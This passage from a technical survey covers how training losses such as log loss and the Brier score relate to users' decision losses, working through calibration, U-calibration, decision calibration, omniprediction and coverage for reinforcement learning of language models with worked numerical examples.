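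A more direct fix is to replace the likelihood with the decision loss, which *Bayesian inference for the learning rate in Generalised Bayesian inference* (2025) treats as a generalisation of adjusting the likelihood's power. The clinic could then learn that model B is better for its purposes, but only slowly, because the two models lead to different decisions only for low-risk patients and the average difference of 0.02 is small compared with the variation between patients. The clinic would need data on about 740 low-risk patients for the difference to reach two standard errors.

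### Training on the decision loss

Decision-focused learning trains a model to produce forecasts that lead to good decisions. *A Dual Perspective on Decision-Focused Learning* (Rodriguez-Diaz, Bansak and Paulson, 2025) studies problems such as assigning workers to jobs, where an optimisation program turns forecasts into a decision. As with a single threshold, the decision loss provides little useful gradient for training. Existing methods address this with smoother losses or a differentiable version of the program, but they must run the optimisation repeatedly during training.

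Rodriguez-Diaz and colleagues run the optimiser only occasionally, to calculate shadow prices for the shared constraints, such as a limit on total capacity. Between updates, the model trains on a smoothed choice among options, each scored by its forecast value minus its shadow price. On two types of problem, this produced decisions at least as good as those from the leading methods, with far fewer runs of the optimiser.

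Their theorem bounds the loss in decision quality by a multiple of the gap between the model's training loss and the lowest training loss in its class, plus a term that vanishes as the smoothing is reduced. But it compares the model's decisions with those of someone who knows the actual outcomes. As stated, the bound can therefore hold only if some model in the class decides as well as that person, and a misspecified class may contain no such model. The theorem also assumes that the best option always beats the next best by a fixed margin, which excludes the near-ties that make small forecast errors harmful.

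Sharma considers a less extreme choice, a proper loss that puts more weight on the thresholds users are likely to have. The designer has several candidate distributions of thresholds, a fixed total weight to distribute and a minimum weight for every threshold. The best design for the worst case weights each threshold by the highest candidate density there, scaled to fit the total, or by the minimum weight if that is larger. With three candidate distributions, centred on 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8, this reduces the guaranteed ratio of excess decision loss to excess training loss from 1.75 under the Brier score to 1.22.

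Sharma tested the design on synthetic data with two features, using 1,500 training cases and 12,000 test cases in each of 20 runs. For every loss, Sharma trained the same model, a logistic regression that is linear in the features. In one setting the true probabilities had this form, and in the other they also depended on a sine wave and the product of the features. The table shows the average excess decision loss, multiplied by 1,000, for whichever of the three user groups fared worst.

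| Training loss | Model family correct | Model family wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Log loss | 0.27 | 17.7 |
| Brier score | 0.32 | 17.0 |
| Weight based on the average density | 0.32 | 17.0 |
| Worst-case design | 0.30 | 17.0 |

With the wrong model family, the worst-case design reduced excess decision loss by about 4% compared with log loss, but the ordinary Brier score did just as well. With the correct family, log loss had the lowest average excess loss, though the differences were small compared with the standard errors. Using the wrong family raised the excess loss more than fiftyfold under every loss, so a better model would have helped far more than a better loss. These results come from only one simple model on two artificial problems.

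### When training on the right costs backfires

In *Misaligned by Design*, Autor, Caplin and colleagues (2025) report evidence against building the user's decision losses into training. They trained image classifiers with a log loss that counted one class 99 times as heavily as any other, as a hospital might if missing pneumonia were 99 times as bad as a false alarm. They compared this with training on ordinary log loss and then correcting the finished forecasts with the same weights.

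One application used deep neural networks to diagnose chest X-rays, and the other used transformers to label everyday images from the CIFAR collections. The table shows averages over five training runs. Weighted loss is the objective that weighted training minimises, and utility is a weighted score for correct classifications.

| Class given extra weight | Weighted loss, trained with weights | Weighted loss, corrected afterwards | Utility, trained with weights | Utility, corrected afterwards |
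|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pneumonia (X-ray) | 0.805 | 0.749 | 0.292 | 0.309 |
| Cardiomegaly (X-ray) | 0.401 | 0.383 | 0.333 | 0.333 |
| Infiltration (X-ray) | 0.214 | 0.211 | 0.597 | 0.597 |
| Pneumothorax (X-ray) | 0.370 | 0.347 | 0.355 | 0.363 |
| Cat (CIFAR-10) | 0.033 | 0.024 | 0.988 | 0.989 |
| Maple tree (CIFAR-100) | 0.188 | 0.159 | 0.960 | 0.969 |

Correcting afterwards gave a lower weighted loss every time, by 1% to 27%. The gains in utility were smaller, and there were none on two of the X-ray tasks. The correction is essential because ordinary training without it did significantly worse than weighted training on the weighted objectives.

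Autor and colleagues explain the result by separating what a classifier learns about an image from how it reports it. With weights of 99 to 1, the best report for a true probability q is 99q/(99q + 1 − q). A probability of 5% becomes 84%, 50% becomes 99% and 90% becomes 99.9%. Most reports are therefore close to 100% whatever the image shows, so learning to tell images apart reduces the training loss only a little.

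For example, suppose half the images show disease, and a classifier could learn to split the images into a group with a 90% chance of disease and a group with a 10% chance. This would cut ordinary log loss by 53%, but weighted log loss by only 31%, so gradient descent pushes the classifier less strongly to learn the split. For very small probabilities, the weights strengthen this push instead. The experiments are consistent with this explanation but don't isolate it from other effects of weighting on training.

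These results are consistent with the clinic example. Autor and colleagues used flexible networks that can learn useful probabilities across the whole range, whereas the clinic had to choose between two fixed models. Correcting forecasts afterwards works well when the model has learned the distinctions that matter. It could even fix model A, if the clinic noticed that only 8% of the patients given an 11% forecast had the disease. But no correction can separate patients who get the same forecast from a model.

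### Coverage in language models

Developers first train a language model to predict text, scoring its predictions by log loss, and often then use reinforcement learning, which rewards successful responses. *The Coverage Principle* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, 2025) examines when the first stage prepares a model well for the second. It focuses on whether the model can produce a good response within N attempts, because reinforcement learning cannot reward a response the model never produces.

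The coverage profile at N is the probability that a response drawn from the data distribution is at least N times as likely under that distribution as under the model. Lower values are better. If someone can check about N responses from the model and keep the best, the shortfall in success is of the same order as this probability.

Models with the same log loss can differ greatly in coverage. Suppose each prompt has one correct response. One model always produces it on 99% of prompts but assigns it a probability of e^−1000 on the rest. Another assigns it a probability of e^−10 on every prompt. Both have an excess log loss of 10 nats per response. With 100 attempts per prompt, the first model succeeds on 99% of prompts and the second on about 0.5%.

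Excess log loss does give an upper limit on the coverage profile:

coverage profile at N ≤ KL divergence / (ln N − 1).

This bound is usually too loose to be useful, because the KL divergence of a whole response tends to grow with its length. If the divergence is 10 nats, lowering the bound to 10% takes about e^101 attempts. Chen and colleagues prove a much better bound for the model in a class that fits the training data best. A model that gives many responses less than 1/N of their true probability loses at least ln N nats relative to the true distribution on each one in the training data, so it is unlikely to fit best. Their bound does not explicitly depend on response length and partly improves as N grows, but it assumes that the class contains the true distribution. When it doesn't, coverage may depend on how far the best model is from the truth in KL divergence.

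A small model trained to find paths through graphs shows what can go wrong when no model in the class is right. In 90% of the graphs the correct path followed one rule and in 10% the opposite rule, and the model couldn't learn to tell the two kinds apart. Log loss improved throughout training, but coverage improved at first and then worsened as the model stopped fitting the rarer kind.

A simplified version with one candidate path for each rule shows why. The table compares the forecast that has the lowest log loss to an even split.

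| Probability given to the two paths | Log loss (nats) | Success in one attempt | Success within eight attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% and 10% | 0.33 | 82% | 95.7% |
| 50% and 50% | 0.69 | 50% | 99.6% |

Which model is better depends on the number of attempts, much as the clinic's choice depended on its threshold. Someone who must act on the first answer should prefer the model with the lower log loss.

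*TailSFT* (Malladi, Jelassi and colleagues, 2026) applies this idea to preparing models for reinforcement learning. The method skips training examples whose loss has already fallen the most, so more of the training goes to responses the model still gives low probability. On a graph task, it had a worse log loss than standard training but succeeded more often within eight attempts. On OLMo-3 7B, an open language model, it raised success within 16 attempts in 15 of 18 combinations of training data and benchmark, with the largest gain from 24% to 41%. Success on a single attempt rose in some cases and fell in others.

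They then applied the same reinforcement learning to both versions. In all five comparisons, the version trained with their method ended with a higher single-attempt success rate, by 1.2 to 3.9 percentage points. In the three coding comparisons, that version had started with the lower rate, so choosing the starting model by single-attempt success would have picked the one that ended up worse.

Other work supports the link. *RL Excursions during Pre-Training* (2026) finds that models that do better over repeated attempts before reinforcement learning generally do better after it. In *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models* (2026), a model first trained on a correct derivation quickly reached about 85% exact matches under reinforcement learning, while the unmodified model stalled near 10%. *Beyond Validation Loss* (2026) finds a similar pattern in robot control,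 where later stages of training can raise average success but lower the chance that at least one of many attempts succeeds.

Coverage is harder to measure than log loss because it depends on the unknown true probability of each response. Developers can use success over repeated attempts as a substitute, but only on tasks where they can check the answers. Chen and colleagues also propose choosing among saved versions of a model by a tournament. For each version, the tournament counts how often each other version gives a held-out response at least N times the probability that this one does. It then selects the version whose highest count is smallest. Their guarantee holds even if none of the versions is correct.

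## Regret on arbitrary sequences

Hutter's loss bound requires the truth to be among the learner's hypotheses, but the log-loss bound behind it does not. On any sequence, a Bayesian mixture's log-loss regret against a hypothesis with prior weight w is at most ln(1/w). But low log-loss regret on an arbitrary sequence does not guarantee low decision regret. A forecaster's log-loss regret can stay at a few nats while someone who acts on the forecasts makes twice as many mistakes as someone who gives the same answer every time.

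### A user who is always wrong

The Krichevsky–Trofimov forecaster predicts ones and zeros from their past frequencies, after adding half a count to each. After *a* ones and *b* zeros, it predicts a one with probability (*a* + ½)/(*a* + *b* + 1). This is the forecast of a Bayesian mixture over coins of every possible bias. On any sequence of *n* outcomes, its log-loss regret against the best constant forecast is at most ½ ln *n* + ln 2, which is 4.1 nats for 1,000 rounds.

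Suppose the outcomes alternate, starting with a 1. A user guesses each one, loses 1 for every wrong guess, and guesses 0 when the forecast is exactly 50%.

| Round | Forecast probability of a 1 | Guess | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 0 | 1 |
| 2 | 75% | 1 | 0 |
| 3 | 50% | 0 | 1 |
| 4 | 62.5% | 1 | 0 |
| 999 | 50% | 0 | 1 |
| 1,000 | 50.05% | 1 | 0 |

In odd-numbered rounds the log loss is ln 2, the same as for a constant forecast of 50%. In round 2k the forecaster gives the actual outcome a probability of (2k − 1)/(4k), so the loss exceeds ln 2 by ln(2k/(2k − 1)). Over the 500 even-numbered rounds, this excess sums to about ½ ln(500π), or 3.7 nats. The forecaster's total log loss is therefore 696.8 nats, against 693.1 for the best constant forecast.

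The user, however, is wrong 1,000 times, while someone who always guesses 0 is wrong 500 times. Decision regret therefore grows by half a mistake per round on average, while log-loss regret grows only logarithmically.

These mistakes barely affect log loss because a forecast near 50% incurs a loss of about ln 2 whichever outcome occurs. This insensitivity would be harmless if true probabilities existed and the forecasts were close to them, since either guess would be wrong about half the time. But on an arbitrary sequence, the outcome forecast as less likely can occur every time.

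Hutter's bound still holds, because it applies to the average over sequences drawn from a true hypothesis. If the outcomes were tosses of a fair coin, this user would make 500 errors on average, as would anyone else. The alternating sequence is one of 2^1,000 equally likely possibilities, so a very bad result on it hardly changes the average.

If we instead treat the alternating rule as the truth, the truth lies outside the forecaster's class. Someone who knew the rule would have no log loss, so the forecaster's excess is its full loss of 696.8 nats, or about 1,005 bits. Each wrong guess adds at least one bit, so the user can make at most 1,005 errors, and makes 1,000.

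### Why a larger class is not enough

Adding the alternating rule to the mixture with a prior weight of 1% would limit the user to six errors on this sequence, but another sequence would defeat the enlarged mixture. In the mailing-list thread *Hutter's decision-theoretic argument for Solomonoff induction*, Ebtekar (2022) asked whether Solomonoff induction escapes the problem because its class includes every computable rule. Tor Lattimore, who studies online learning, replied that no deterministic method can. For any such method, as in Putnam's argument, some sequence makes every guess wrong, and on that sequence either "always 0" or "always 1" is wrong at most half the time. Ebtekar found this odd because the forecasts seem to approach 50% while the chosen action is wrong every time.

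Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland (2026), in *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction*, confirm that Solomonoff induction's regret in wrong guesses can grow in proportion to the number of rounds, even though its log-loss regret stays bounded. They add that the sequence causing this growth seems unlikely to arise naturally. No program can generate it, because Solomonoff induction makes only finitely many errors on any sequence that a program generates. They speculate that a bound for other losses might still be possible, with an extra term for how much the sequence depends on the uncomputable mixture.

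That defence does not work for forecasters that people can run, because an adversary can compute their forecasts. The Krichevsky–Trofimov forecaster fails even on one of the simplest sequences.

### Weighting actions by their own losses

Hutter replied to Ebtekar that Bayesian mixtures are adequate for log loss, but that other losses require a somewhat different way of combining predictors. A standard method is the Hedge algorithm, which picks each action with probability proportional to exp(ηU), where U is the total utility the action would have earned so far and η is a learning rate. The weights depend on the user's own gains and losses instead of log loss. With N actions and T rounds, the expected regret is of order √(T ln N) on any sequence.

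Randomizing the guesses is not enough to keep regret low. If the user of the Krichevsky–Trofimov forecaster guessed 1 with probability equal to the forecast, they would make about 502 errors on the alternating sequence, close to the number for the best constant guess. But if 60% of the outcomes were 1s, in no predictable order, they would be wrong about 48% of the time, compared with 40% for always guessing 1. Hedge avoids this by favouring the better action more strongly as its lead grows. With a learning rate of 1/√1,000, and utilities of plus or minus one half for right and wrong guesses, the probability of guessing 0 falls to 4% once 1s lead by 100.

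### One forecast for every user

Hedge requires the user's losses as input, but a weather service has many users and doesn't know their losses. Kleinberg, Paes Leme and colleagues (2023), in *U-Calibration*, look for a single sequence of forecasts that works for every user. They define U-calibration error as the largest regret under any proper loss with values between −1 and 1. They measure regret against the best constant forecast, which for every proper loss is the base rate, the fraction of the time the event occurred.

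If a user takes the best response to each forecast, their decision loss is a proper loss on the forecasts. So if U-calibration error grows more slowly than T, every such user with bounded losses does at least as well, on average in the long run, as they would by always acting on the base rate. Calibrated forecasts also ensure this, but no method can guarantee a calibration error as low as the U-calibration error achieved below.

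Low regret under a single proper loss does not give the same protection, even when the outcomes are not chosen to defeat the forecaster. In an example adapted from Kleinberg and colleagues, it rains on 500 of 1,000 days, and every forecast is either 95% or 5%. The forecast is 95% on 400 of the rainy days and 5% on 400 of the dry days.

| | Total log loss (nats) | Decision loss |
|---|---|---|
| Forecasts of 95% or 5% | 640 | 100 |
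| Constant forecast of 50% | 693 | 50 |

The user loses 0.1 for a false alarm and 0.9 for a miss, and so takes precautions when the forecast is above 10%. With the constant forecast, the user takes precautions every day and loses 0.1 on each of the 500 dry days, for a total loss of 50. With the varying forecasts, the user has 100 misses and 100 false alarms, for a total loss of 100. The user therefore loses twice as much with the varying forecasts, even though their log-loss regret is minus 53 nats. Kleinberg and colleagues give a version with forecasts of 0% and 100% that uses the Brier score. They also prove that for any bounded proper loss, a forecaster can have low regret under it and regret proportional to T under another.

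### V-shaped losses and the √T rate

Low regret for every user with a single threshold guarantees low regret under every bounded proper loss. Kleinberg and colleagues call the loss of a user with threshold v a V-shaped loss. On their scale, when the true probability is p, the lowest achievable expected loss is −|p − v|, whose graph is an upside-down V with its point at v. Every proper loss with values between −1 and 1 is a mixture of these losses with a total weight of at most 2, apart from terms that don't affect regret. U-calibration error is therefore at most twice the largest regret under any V-shaped loss.

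Log loss is outside the class because it is unbounded. Written as a mixture of threshold losses, it has infinite total weight, so bounding the regret at every threshold does not bound the log-loss regret.

Kleinberg and colleagues' algorithm, ForecastHedge, imitates a separate Hedge learner for every threshold with a single random forecast:

1. After t − 1 outcomes, calculate the frequency x̄ of 1s so far.
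2. For a user with threshold v, Hedge would choose not to act with probability S(η(t − 1)(v − x̄)), where S(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−2z)) and η = 1/√T.
3. This probability rises with v, so it can serve as a cumulative distribution. Draw a forecast that is at most v with exactly this probability, for every v below 1.

A user who follows the forecast then acts with the same probability as a Hedge learner built for that user's threshold. The expected U-calibration error is of order √T, and even a learner who knows the user's losses in advance cannot achieve a better order. On the alternating sequence with T = 1,000, someone guessing from these forecasts would expect to make about 504 errors instead of 1,000.

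The same forecasts have an infinite expected log loss. After the first outcome, a 1, ForecastHedge forecasts another 1 with a probability of exactly 100% half the time. The second outcome is a 0, so the log loss is infinite in those cases. Low decision regret for every user therefore doesn't imply low log-loss regret either.

### Seeking the best rate for every loss

A rate of √T is the best possible for a fixed threshold, but smoother losses allow much lower regret. Luo, Senapati and Sharan (2024) show in *Optimal Multiclass U-Calibration Error and Beyond* that forecasting the past average has regret of order log T under every Lipschitz proper loss (one that changes at a limited rate as the forecast changes), including the Brier score. Under some bounded proper losses, however, the same forecaster's regret grows in proportion to T, much as the Krichevsky–Trofimov user's did. They also prove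 that, with K possible outcomes, the best worst-case rate over all bounded proper losses is of order √(KT).

ForecastHedge has the opposite weakness. *Toward Simultaneously Optimal Regret in U-Calibration* (Frongillo, Luo and colleagues, 2026) considers a sequence in which the event never happens. When ForecastHedge is run for a million rounds, it has at least a 12% chance of forecasting the event with certainty in each of rounds 2 to 1,001. Its expected squared-loss regret is therefore at least 119, although forecasting the past average would be exactly right from the second round on.

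They solve this by adding random noise to the past average, with a variance of about 1/t in round t. The noise raises expected squared loss by its variance, which adds up to about ln T, or 14 over a million rounds. It is still large enough near each threshold to keep regret there to order √T. For K outcomes, their method has regret of about K^(5/4)√T under every bounded proper loss and of order log T under smooth ones, which have limited curvature.

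*Dirichlet Follow-the-Leader Closes the Gap in Simultaneous Multiclass U-Calibration* (Dewasurendra, 2026) removes the excess dependence on K with a simple forecaster. Each round, the forecaster gives the past outcomes fresh random weights and forecasts their weighted frequencies. Its expected regret is at most 4√(KT) under any proper loss between −1 and 1, and at most 2.5β(1 + ln T) if the loss's curvature is at most β. On the alternating sequence, a user would make about 513 errors in 1,000 rounds on average.

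This guarantee covers each user's expected regret separately, so in every run some user, perhaps a different one each time, could still do much worse. Dewasurendra also notes that no guarantee is possible if an adversary sees the current forecast before choosing the outcome, so random forecasts, which protect users from patterns in the outcomes, don't protect them when outcomes react to the published number.

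Neither of these forecasters has a guarantee for log loss, and Dewasurendra's again has infinite log loss on the alternating sequence, because after a single 1 it forecasts another 1 with certainty. *Calibeating for General Proper Losses* (Fichtl, Guzmán and Mehta, 2026) gives a single algorithm with regret of order log T under log loss, squared loss and every Lipschitz proper loss, but this result does not cover the number of wrong guesses. Frongillo and colleagues say it is still open whether one forecaster can achieve the best rate for every proper loss, and even which losses allow which rates.

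### When the comparison class can use context

The base rate is a weak standard. On the alternating sequence, a rule based on whether the round is odd or even makes no errors, while U-calibration permits about 500. *Omniprediction for All Mixable Proper Losses and Beyond* (Liu, Luo and Ratliff, 2026) compares the forecaster with a finite class of predictors that also receive some context in each round, such as the date or the air pressure.

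They show that a single forecaster can have regret that doesn't grow with T under log loss and squared loss, and regret of about √T in the number of wrong guesses. The failure on the alternating sequence is therefore not a necessary consequence of low log-loss regret. But the designer has to aim for both guarantees, since the first doesn't imply the second.

They then ask for low regret under every mixable proper loss at once. These are the proper losses whose weight at each threshold is at most a fixed multiple of log loss's weight. In a realizable problem, a mixture's excess log loss is bounded, so by Painsky and Wornell's reasoning its excess under each of these losses would be bounded too. On arbitrary sequences, however, the best possible regret grows as about T^(1/3), even for a class of two predictors.

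The proof of the lower bound divides the rounds into K phases, each with its own probability of a 1. It compares the forecaster with two predictors, one always slightly too high and the other always slightly too low. Chance makes the frequency in each phase differ from its probability by about √(K/T), which favours one of the predictors. After seeing the outcomes, an adversary picks a loss with extra weight on the thresholds where chance favoured one predictor. The forecaster could not have known which phases these would be, and its expected regret grows by a constant amount per phase. The thresholds for different phases must not overlap, which limits K to about T^(1/3).

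The result is even worse when all bounded proper losses are considered. Liu and colleagues prove that an adversary can force any forecaster to have an expected regret of at least T/12, again with only two predictors. Given a context x between 0 and 0.75, one predictor forecasts x and the other forecasts x + 0.25. The outcomes are fair coin tosses. The adversary lowers the next context after each 1 and raises it after each 0, halving the step each time. Some threshold v therefore lies below every context that came with a 1 and above every context that came with a 0. A user with threshold v who followed the first predictor would never have made a mistake, and neither would a user with threshold v + 0.25 who followed the second.

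A forecast close to x is too low to make the second of these users act, and a forecast close to x + 0.25 always makes the first user act. So in each round, at least one of them takes an action that is wrong half the time.

The table compares the best rates, ignoring logarithmic factors when the regret is a power of T.

| Losses to cover at once | Against constant forecasts | Against a finite class that sees context |
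|---|---|---|
| Log loss and squared loss | log T | Constant |
| All proper losses with a given Lipschitz limit | log T | T^(1/3) |
| All bounded proper losses | √T | T |

The first row looks better with context only because that class is finite, whereas there are infinitely many constant forecasts.

The impossibility result depends on predictors that can output any number and users who can have any threshold. Earlier work that Liu and colleagues cite shows that regret of about √T is possible if the predictors use only a fixed, finite set of values, such as whole percentages. The same rate is possible for any finite list of bounded losses fixed in advance. A forecaster who wants to protect users on arbitrary sequences and compete with predictors that use context therefore has to restrict either the predictors' outputs or the users' losses before the first forecast.

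## Calibration and decision calibration

The user who guessed wrong in all 1,000 rounds of the alternating sequence could have noticed that the Krichevsky–Trofimov forecast was exactly 50% in 500 of those rounds, and that a 1 followed every time. A calibrated forecaster can't fail like this, because a 1 must follow half of its 50% forecasts. Anyone can check for this failure without knowing the user's losses.

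### Why users can trust calibrated forecasts

If forecasts are perfectly calibrated, taking the best response to each one gives an average decision loss no higher than that of any other fixed rule from forecasts to actions. Gopalan and Hu (2025), in *Calibration through the Lens of Indistinguishability*, give a short proof, which goes as follows for a yes-or-no event:

1. Take all the cases with the same forecast v. A rule that sees only the forecast takes the same action in all of them.
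2. The event occurs in a fraction v of these cases. An action that loses A if the event occurs and B if it doesn't therefore has an average loss of vA + (1 − v)B.
3. This is also the expected loss that the user calculates from the forecast. The best response is the action that makes it smallest.
4. The best response therefore does at least as well as any other rule at every value of v, and so on average.

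The third step also means that users can work out their average loss in advance from the forecasts alone.

Conversely, if the best response beats every other rule in every decision problem, the forecasts are calibrated. Suppose a user must name a number and loses the square of its distance from the outcome. The best response is to repeat the forecast. If the event's actual frequency differs from the forecast, naming that frequency instead would lower the average loss by the square of the difference.

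### What calibration leaves out

A forecaster who reports the base rate every day is perfectly calibrated. Suppose it rains on 2% of high-pressure days and 38% of low-pressure days, and the two kinds of day are equally common. A user loses 0.1 for carrying an umbrella on a dry day and 0.9 for not having one in the rain, so the decision threshold is a 10% chance of rain.

| Forecaster | Forecasts | Average decision loss |
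|---|---|---|
| Reports the base rate | 20% | 0.08 |
| Reads the barometer | 2% or 38% | 0.04 |
| Knows the outcome | 0% or 100% | 0 |

All three forecasters are calibrated. They can give different forecasts for the same day because each forecast describes a different set of days.

Excess log loss reflects both miscalibration and missing information. Let p be the true probability in a given case, q the forecast, and r the frequency of the event among all cases with that forecast. Averaged over cases,

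excess log loss = average KL(r‖q) + average KL(p‖r).

The first term is the loss from miscalibration, and the second is the loss from giving the same forecast to cases that differ. If the barometer's 2% and 38% are the true probabilities, the first term is zero for the base-rate forecaster and the second is 0.119 nats. A small excess log loss therefore implies good calibration, but the converse doesn't hold.

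Excess decision loss divides in the same way. Calibration ensures that users lose nothing by trusting the forecasts, but their excess loss may still be large because the forecasts contain little information.

### Two measures of calibration error

Real forecasts are never perfectly calibrated. Expected calibration error, the most common measure of the error, is the average distance between a forecast and the frequency of the event among cases with that forecast. Suppose half the forecasts are 40% and half are 60%, and the event occurs in 20% of the cases with a 40% forecast and 80% of the cases with a 60% forecast. The expected calibration error is then 0.2.

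*Calibration Error for Decision Making* (Hu and Wu, 2024) uses this example to show that the measure can overstate the harm. A user who must guess whether it will rain, and loses 1 if wrong, guesses "dry" when the forecast chance of rain is 40% and "rain" when it is 60%. Correcting the forecasts to 20% and 80% would change neither guess, so the miscalibration does this user no harm.

Calibration decision loss is the most that a user's average loss could fall if each forecast were replaced by the actual frequency of the outcome when that forecast was made. The maximum is taken over all decision problems with losses between 0 and 1, regardless of the number of actions. It also equals the largest swap regret of any user facing such a problem, where swap regret is the most that the user could have reduced their average loss in hindsight by consistently swapping each action for another.

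In the example, the worst case is a user who can also decline to guess. If declining carries a loss of 0.39, the user declines at a forecast of 40%, because the expected loss from guessing "dry" appears to be 0.40. Guessing "dry" would actually have lost only 0.20 on average. The same happens at 60%, so the user loses an average of 0.19 more than necessary at both forecasts. As the loss from declining rises towards 0.40, this excess approaches 0.20, which is the calibration decision loss here.

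The two measures constrain each other:

(expected calibration error)² ≤ calibration decision loss ≤ 2 × expected calibration error.

The squared term comes from the user who names a number and loses the squared distance between it and the outcome. Two forecasters described by Gopalan and Hu show that either limit can be nearly exact. Both have an expected calibration error of 0.05 in this table.

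| Forecasts | Actual frequencies | Calibration decision loss |
|---|---|---|
| Always 50% | 55% | 0.10 |
| Spread evenly from 5% to 100% | 5 points below each forecast | At most 0.0027 |

In the first row, someone who always guesses "no" is wrong in 55% of cases, while always guessing "yes" would be wrong in 45%. In the second row, a user with a threshold of 50% makes mistakes only when the forecast is between 50% and 55%, which happens about 5% of the time. Spreading out the forecasts therefore protects even a user with a fixed threshold, whereas the earlier result for a single forecast removed the square root from the bound on users' average loss by spreading out their thresholds.

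### How fast the errors can shrink

On arbitrary sequences, a forecaster must randomize to achieve either kind of calibration. Otherwise an adversary could always choose the less likely outcome, as in Putnam's argument, and keep the expected calibration error at one half or more. Gopalan and Hu list the best known rates when the adversary knows the forecaster's method but not the random draw:

| Error, summed over T rounds | Best known guarantee | Proven lower limit |
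|---|---|---|
| Expected calibration error | Slightly below T^(2/3) | About T^0.544 |
| Calibration decision loss | √T log T | √T |

Halving the guaranteed average error takes nearly eight times as many rounds for expected calibration error, but only a little more than four times as many for calibration decision loss.

Hu and Wu's algorithm achieves the second guarantee with a grid of about √T/log T possible forecasts. It tracks how far the outcomes have run above or below each grid value and gives more weight to the largest errors. It then draws a forecast at random from a distribution under which the weighted error barely grows in expectation, whatever the outcome. A grid value used n times ends up with an error of order 1/√n, apart from logarithmic factors and rounding.

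A simplified example shows why that is enough. Suppose there are 100 million rounds and 10,000 grid values, each used 10,000 times and each off by 0.01. The expected calibration error is 0.01. If someone uses the forecasts to guess yes or no, only forecasts within 0.01 of one half can mislead them, and these make up about 2% of the total. Each of these raises the expected loss by at most 0.02, so the average excess loss over all rounds is at most 0.0004.

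This guarantee is stronger than a bound on U-calibration error, which compares users' losses only with those from the best constant forecast. Forecasts of 25% on every dry day and 75% on every rainy day have no U-calibration error, yet a user with a threshold of 20% would carry an umbrella every day. Hu and Wu's bound also doesn't worsen as the number of actions grows, unlike an earlier bound on swap regret.

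### Decision calibration for many outcomes

A doctor looking at a skin lesion may need probabilities for seven conditions. Full calibration requires that, among all patients given the same list of seven probabilities, the conditions occur at exactly those rates. If we round each probability to the nearest 10%, there are 8,008 lists that add up to 100%. With 1,000 possible outcomes, there are about 3 × 10^23, so no dataset could contain enough cases of each.

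A common shortcut is to check only the probability of the most likely outcome. *Calibrating Predictions to Decisions* (Zhao, Kim and colleagues, 2021) shows that this is enough for users who either name an outcome or say "I don't know", but not for users in general. For example, the doctor might treat a lesion that is probably benign because of a 10% chance of melanoma, which the shortcut doesn't check.

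They propose decision calibration, which starts from a list of loss functions that users might have. Each loss has its own best response, a rule that turns forecasts into actions. The forecasts are decision calibrated if, for every loss on the list and every one of these rules with the same set of actions,

average loss if outcomes followed the forecasts = average actual loss.

Users can calculate the left side without seeing any outcomes. The definition makes them two promises:

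- **Accurate estimates of their own loss.** A hospital that uses its own best response can calculate its average loss before it treats anyone. This matters if it never learns what happened to many of its patients.
- **No gain from acting on another listed loss.** A hospital could not reduce its average loss by using the best response of some other hospital on the list. According to the forecasts, its own rule has the lowest expected loss, and the forecasts are right about the average loss from both rules.

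Zhao and colleagues focus on all losses with K actions. Each user's best response divides the possible forecasts into K regions with straight boundaries, one per action. Decision calibration requires the average forecast in each region to match the actual frequencies there, for every such division. A hospital that only chooses between treating and not treating needs forecasts to be right on average among the patients it would treat and among those it would not, but it doesn't need each distinct forecast to be right. For any one user, replacing every forecast with the average of its region would give a fully calibrated forecaster with at most K different forecasts and leave that user's decisions unchanged.

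Their algorithm corrects an existing forecaster:

1. Search for the division into K regions with the largest total mismatch between average forecasts and actual frequencies.
2. In each region, shift all the forecasts by the average error there.
3. Repeat until no division has a total mismatch above a tolerance ε.

Each shift reduces the squared error of the forecasts, which can't fall below zero, so the process must end. Zhao and colleagues prove that it takes on the order of K/ε² steps. The amount of data it needs grows only polynomially with the number of actions and outcomes. The search in the first step is hard to do exactly, so in practice they soften the boundaries and use gradient descent.

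They tested the algorithm on a neural network that classified skin lesions into seven categories with about 90% accuracy. They generated 500 random loss functions, each with three actions, and compared the average loss predicted from the forecasts with the actual average loss. About five steps of recalibration narrowed the gap more than an established method did, both on average and for the worst of the 500 losses. Accuracy also rose by about 0.4 percentage points, and squared error fell by 0.010.

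They repeated the test on ImageNet, a collection of everyday photographs, with between 10 and 1,000 categories. The gap narrowed again. With 1,000 categories, however, the benefit was smaller, and the method took more steps and overfit more easily. Accuracy rose by about 0.3 percentage points on average.

Most of the improvement was in how well users could predict their losses. In the skin-lesion test, the losses themselves fell only slightly. Random loss functions are also a poor guide to how much a particular hospital would gain.

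Corrections that ignore the users' decisions can do harm. Du, Ngo and Wu (2024), in *Reconciling Model Multiplicity for Downstream Decision Making*, examine an earlier method for reconciling two forecasters that disagree. Here is one case of their counterexample, for a hospital that treats anyone whose forecast chance of illness is above 50%:

| | Healthy patient | Ill patient | Squared error | Wrong decisions |
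|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | 40% | 20% | 0.40 | 1 of 2 |
| Model 2 | 60% | 40% | 0.36 | 2 of 2 |
| Model 1 after reconciliation | 60% | 40% | 0.36 | 2 of 2 |

Model 1's forecasts average 30%, but half the patients are ill, so the method raises both forecasts by 20 points. The models now agree and model 1 has a lower squared error, but its forecasts lead to the wrong decision for both patients. Du and colleagues therefore add a step that calibrates the forecasts separately for each action, in each of a finite list of decision problems. Here that step would detect the mistake, because the only patient the hospital treats has a forecast of 60% and is healthy.

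### Omniprediction

The base-rate forecaster satisfies all of these definitions and is also decision calibrated for every loss. Zhao and colleagues avoid ending up with it by starting from an informative forecaster and never appreciably increasing its squared error. Omniprediction instead makes accuracy part of the guarantee. An omnipredictor is a single forecaster whose users do nearly as well as the best rule in a benchmark class, for every loss in a family. The benchmark rules can use everything known about a case, such as the air pressure or a patient's age, and the best rule can differ between losses.

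Gopalan and Hu explain that the 2022 work introducing this idea obtained it from multicalibration, which requires forecasts to be calibrated within each of many overlapping groups as well as overall. Gopalan, Stavropoulos and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Calibration for Decision Making*, use a related argument that shows more directly what the forecasts need. For any benchmark rule:

1. The rule's actual average loss is close to the loss the forecasts predict for it. This holds if the forecasts are right on average among the cases in which the rule takes each action.
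2. The forecasts predict at least as low a loss for the user's best response as for the benchmark rule, because the best response minimises the predicted loss.
3. The best response's actual average loss is close to its predicted loss. Decision calibration ensures this.

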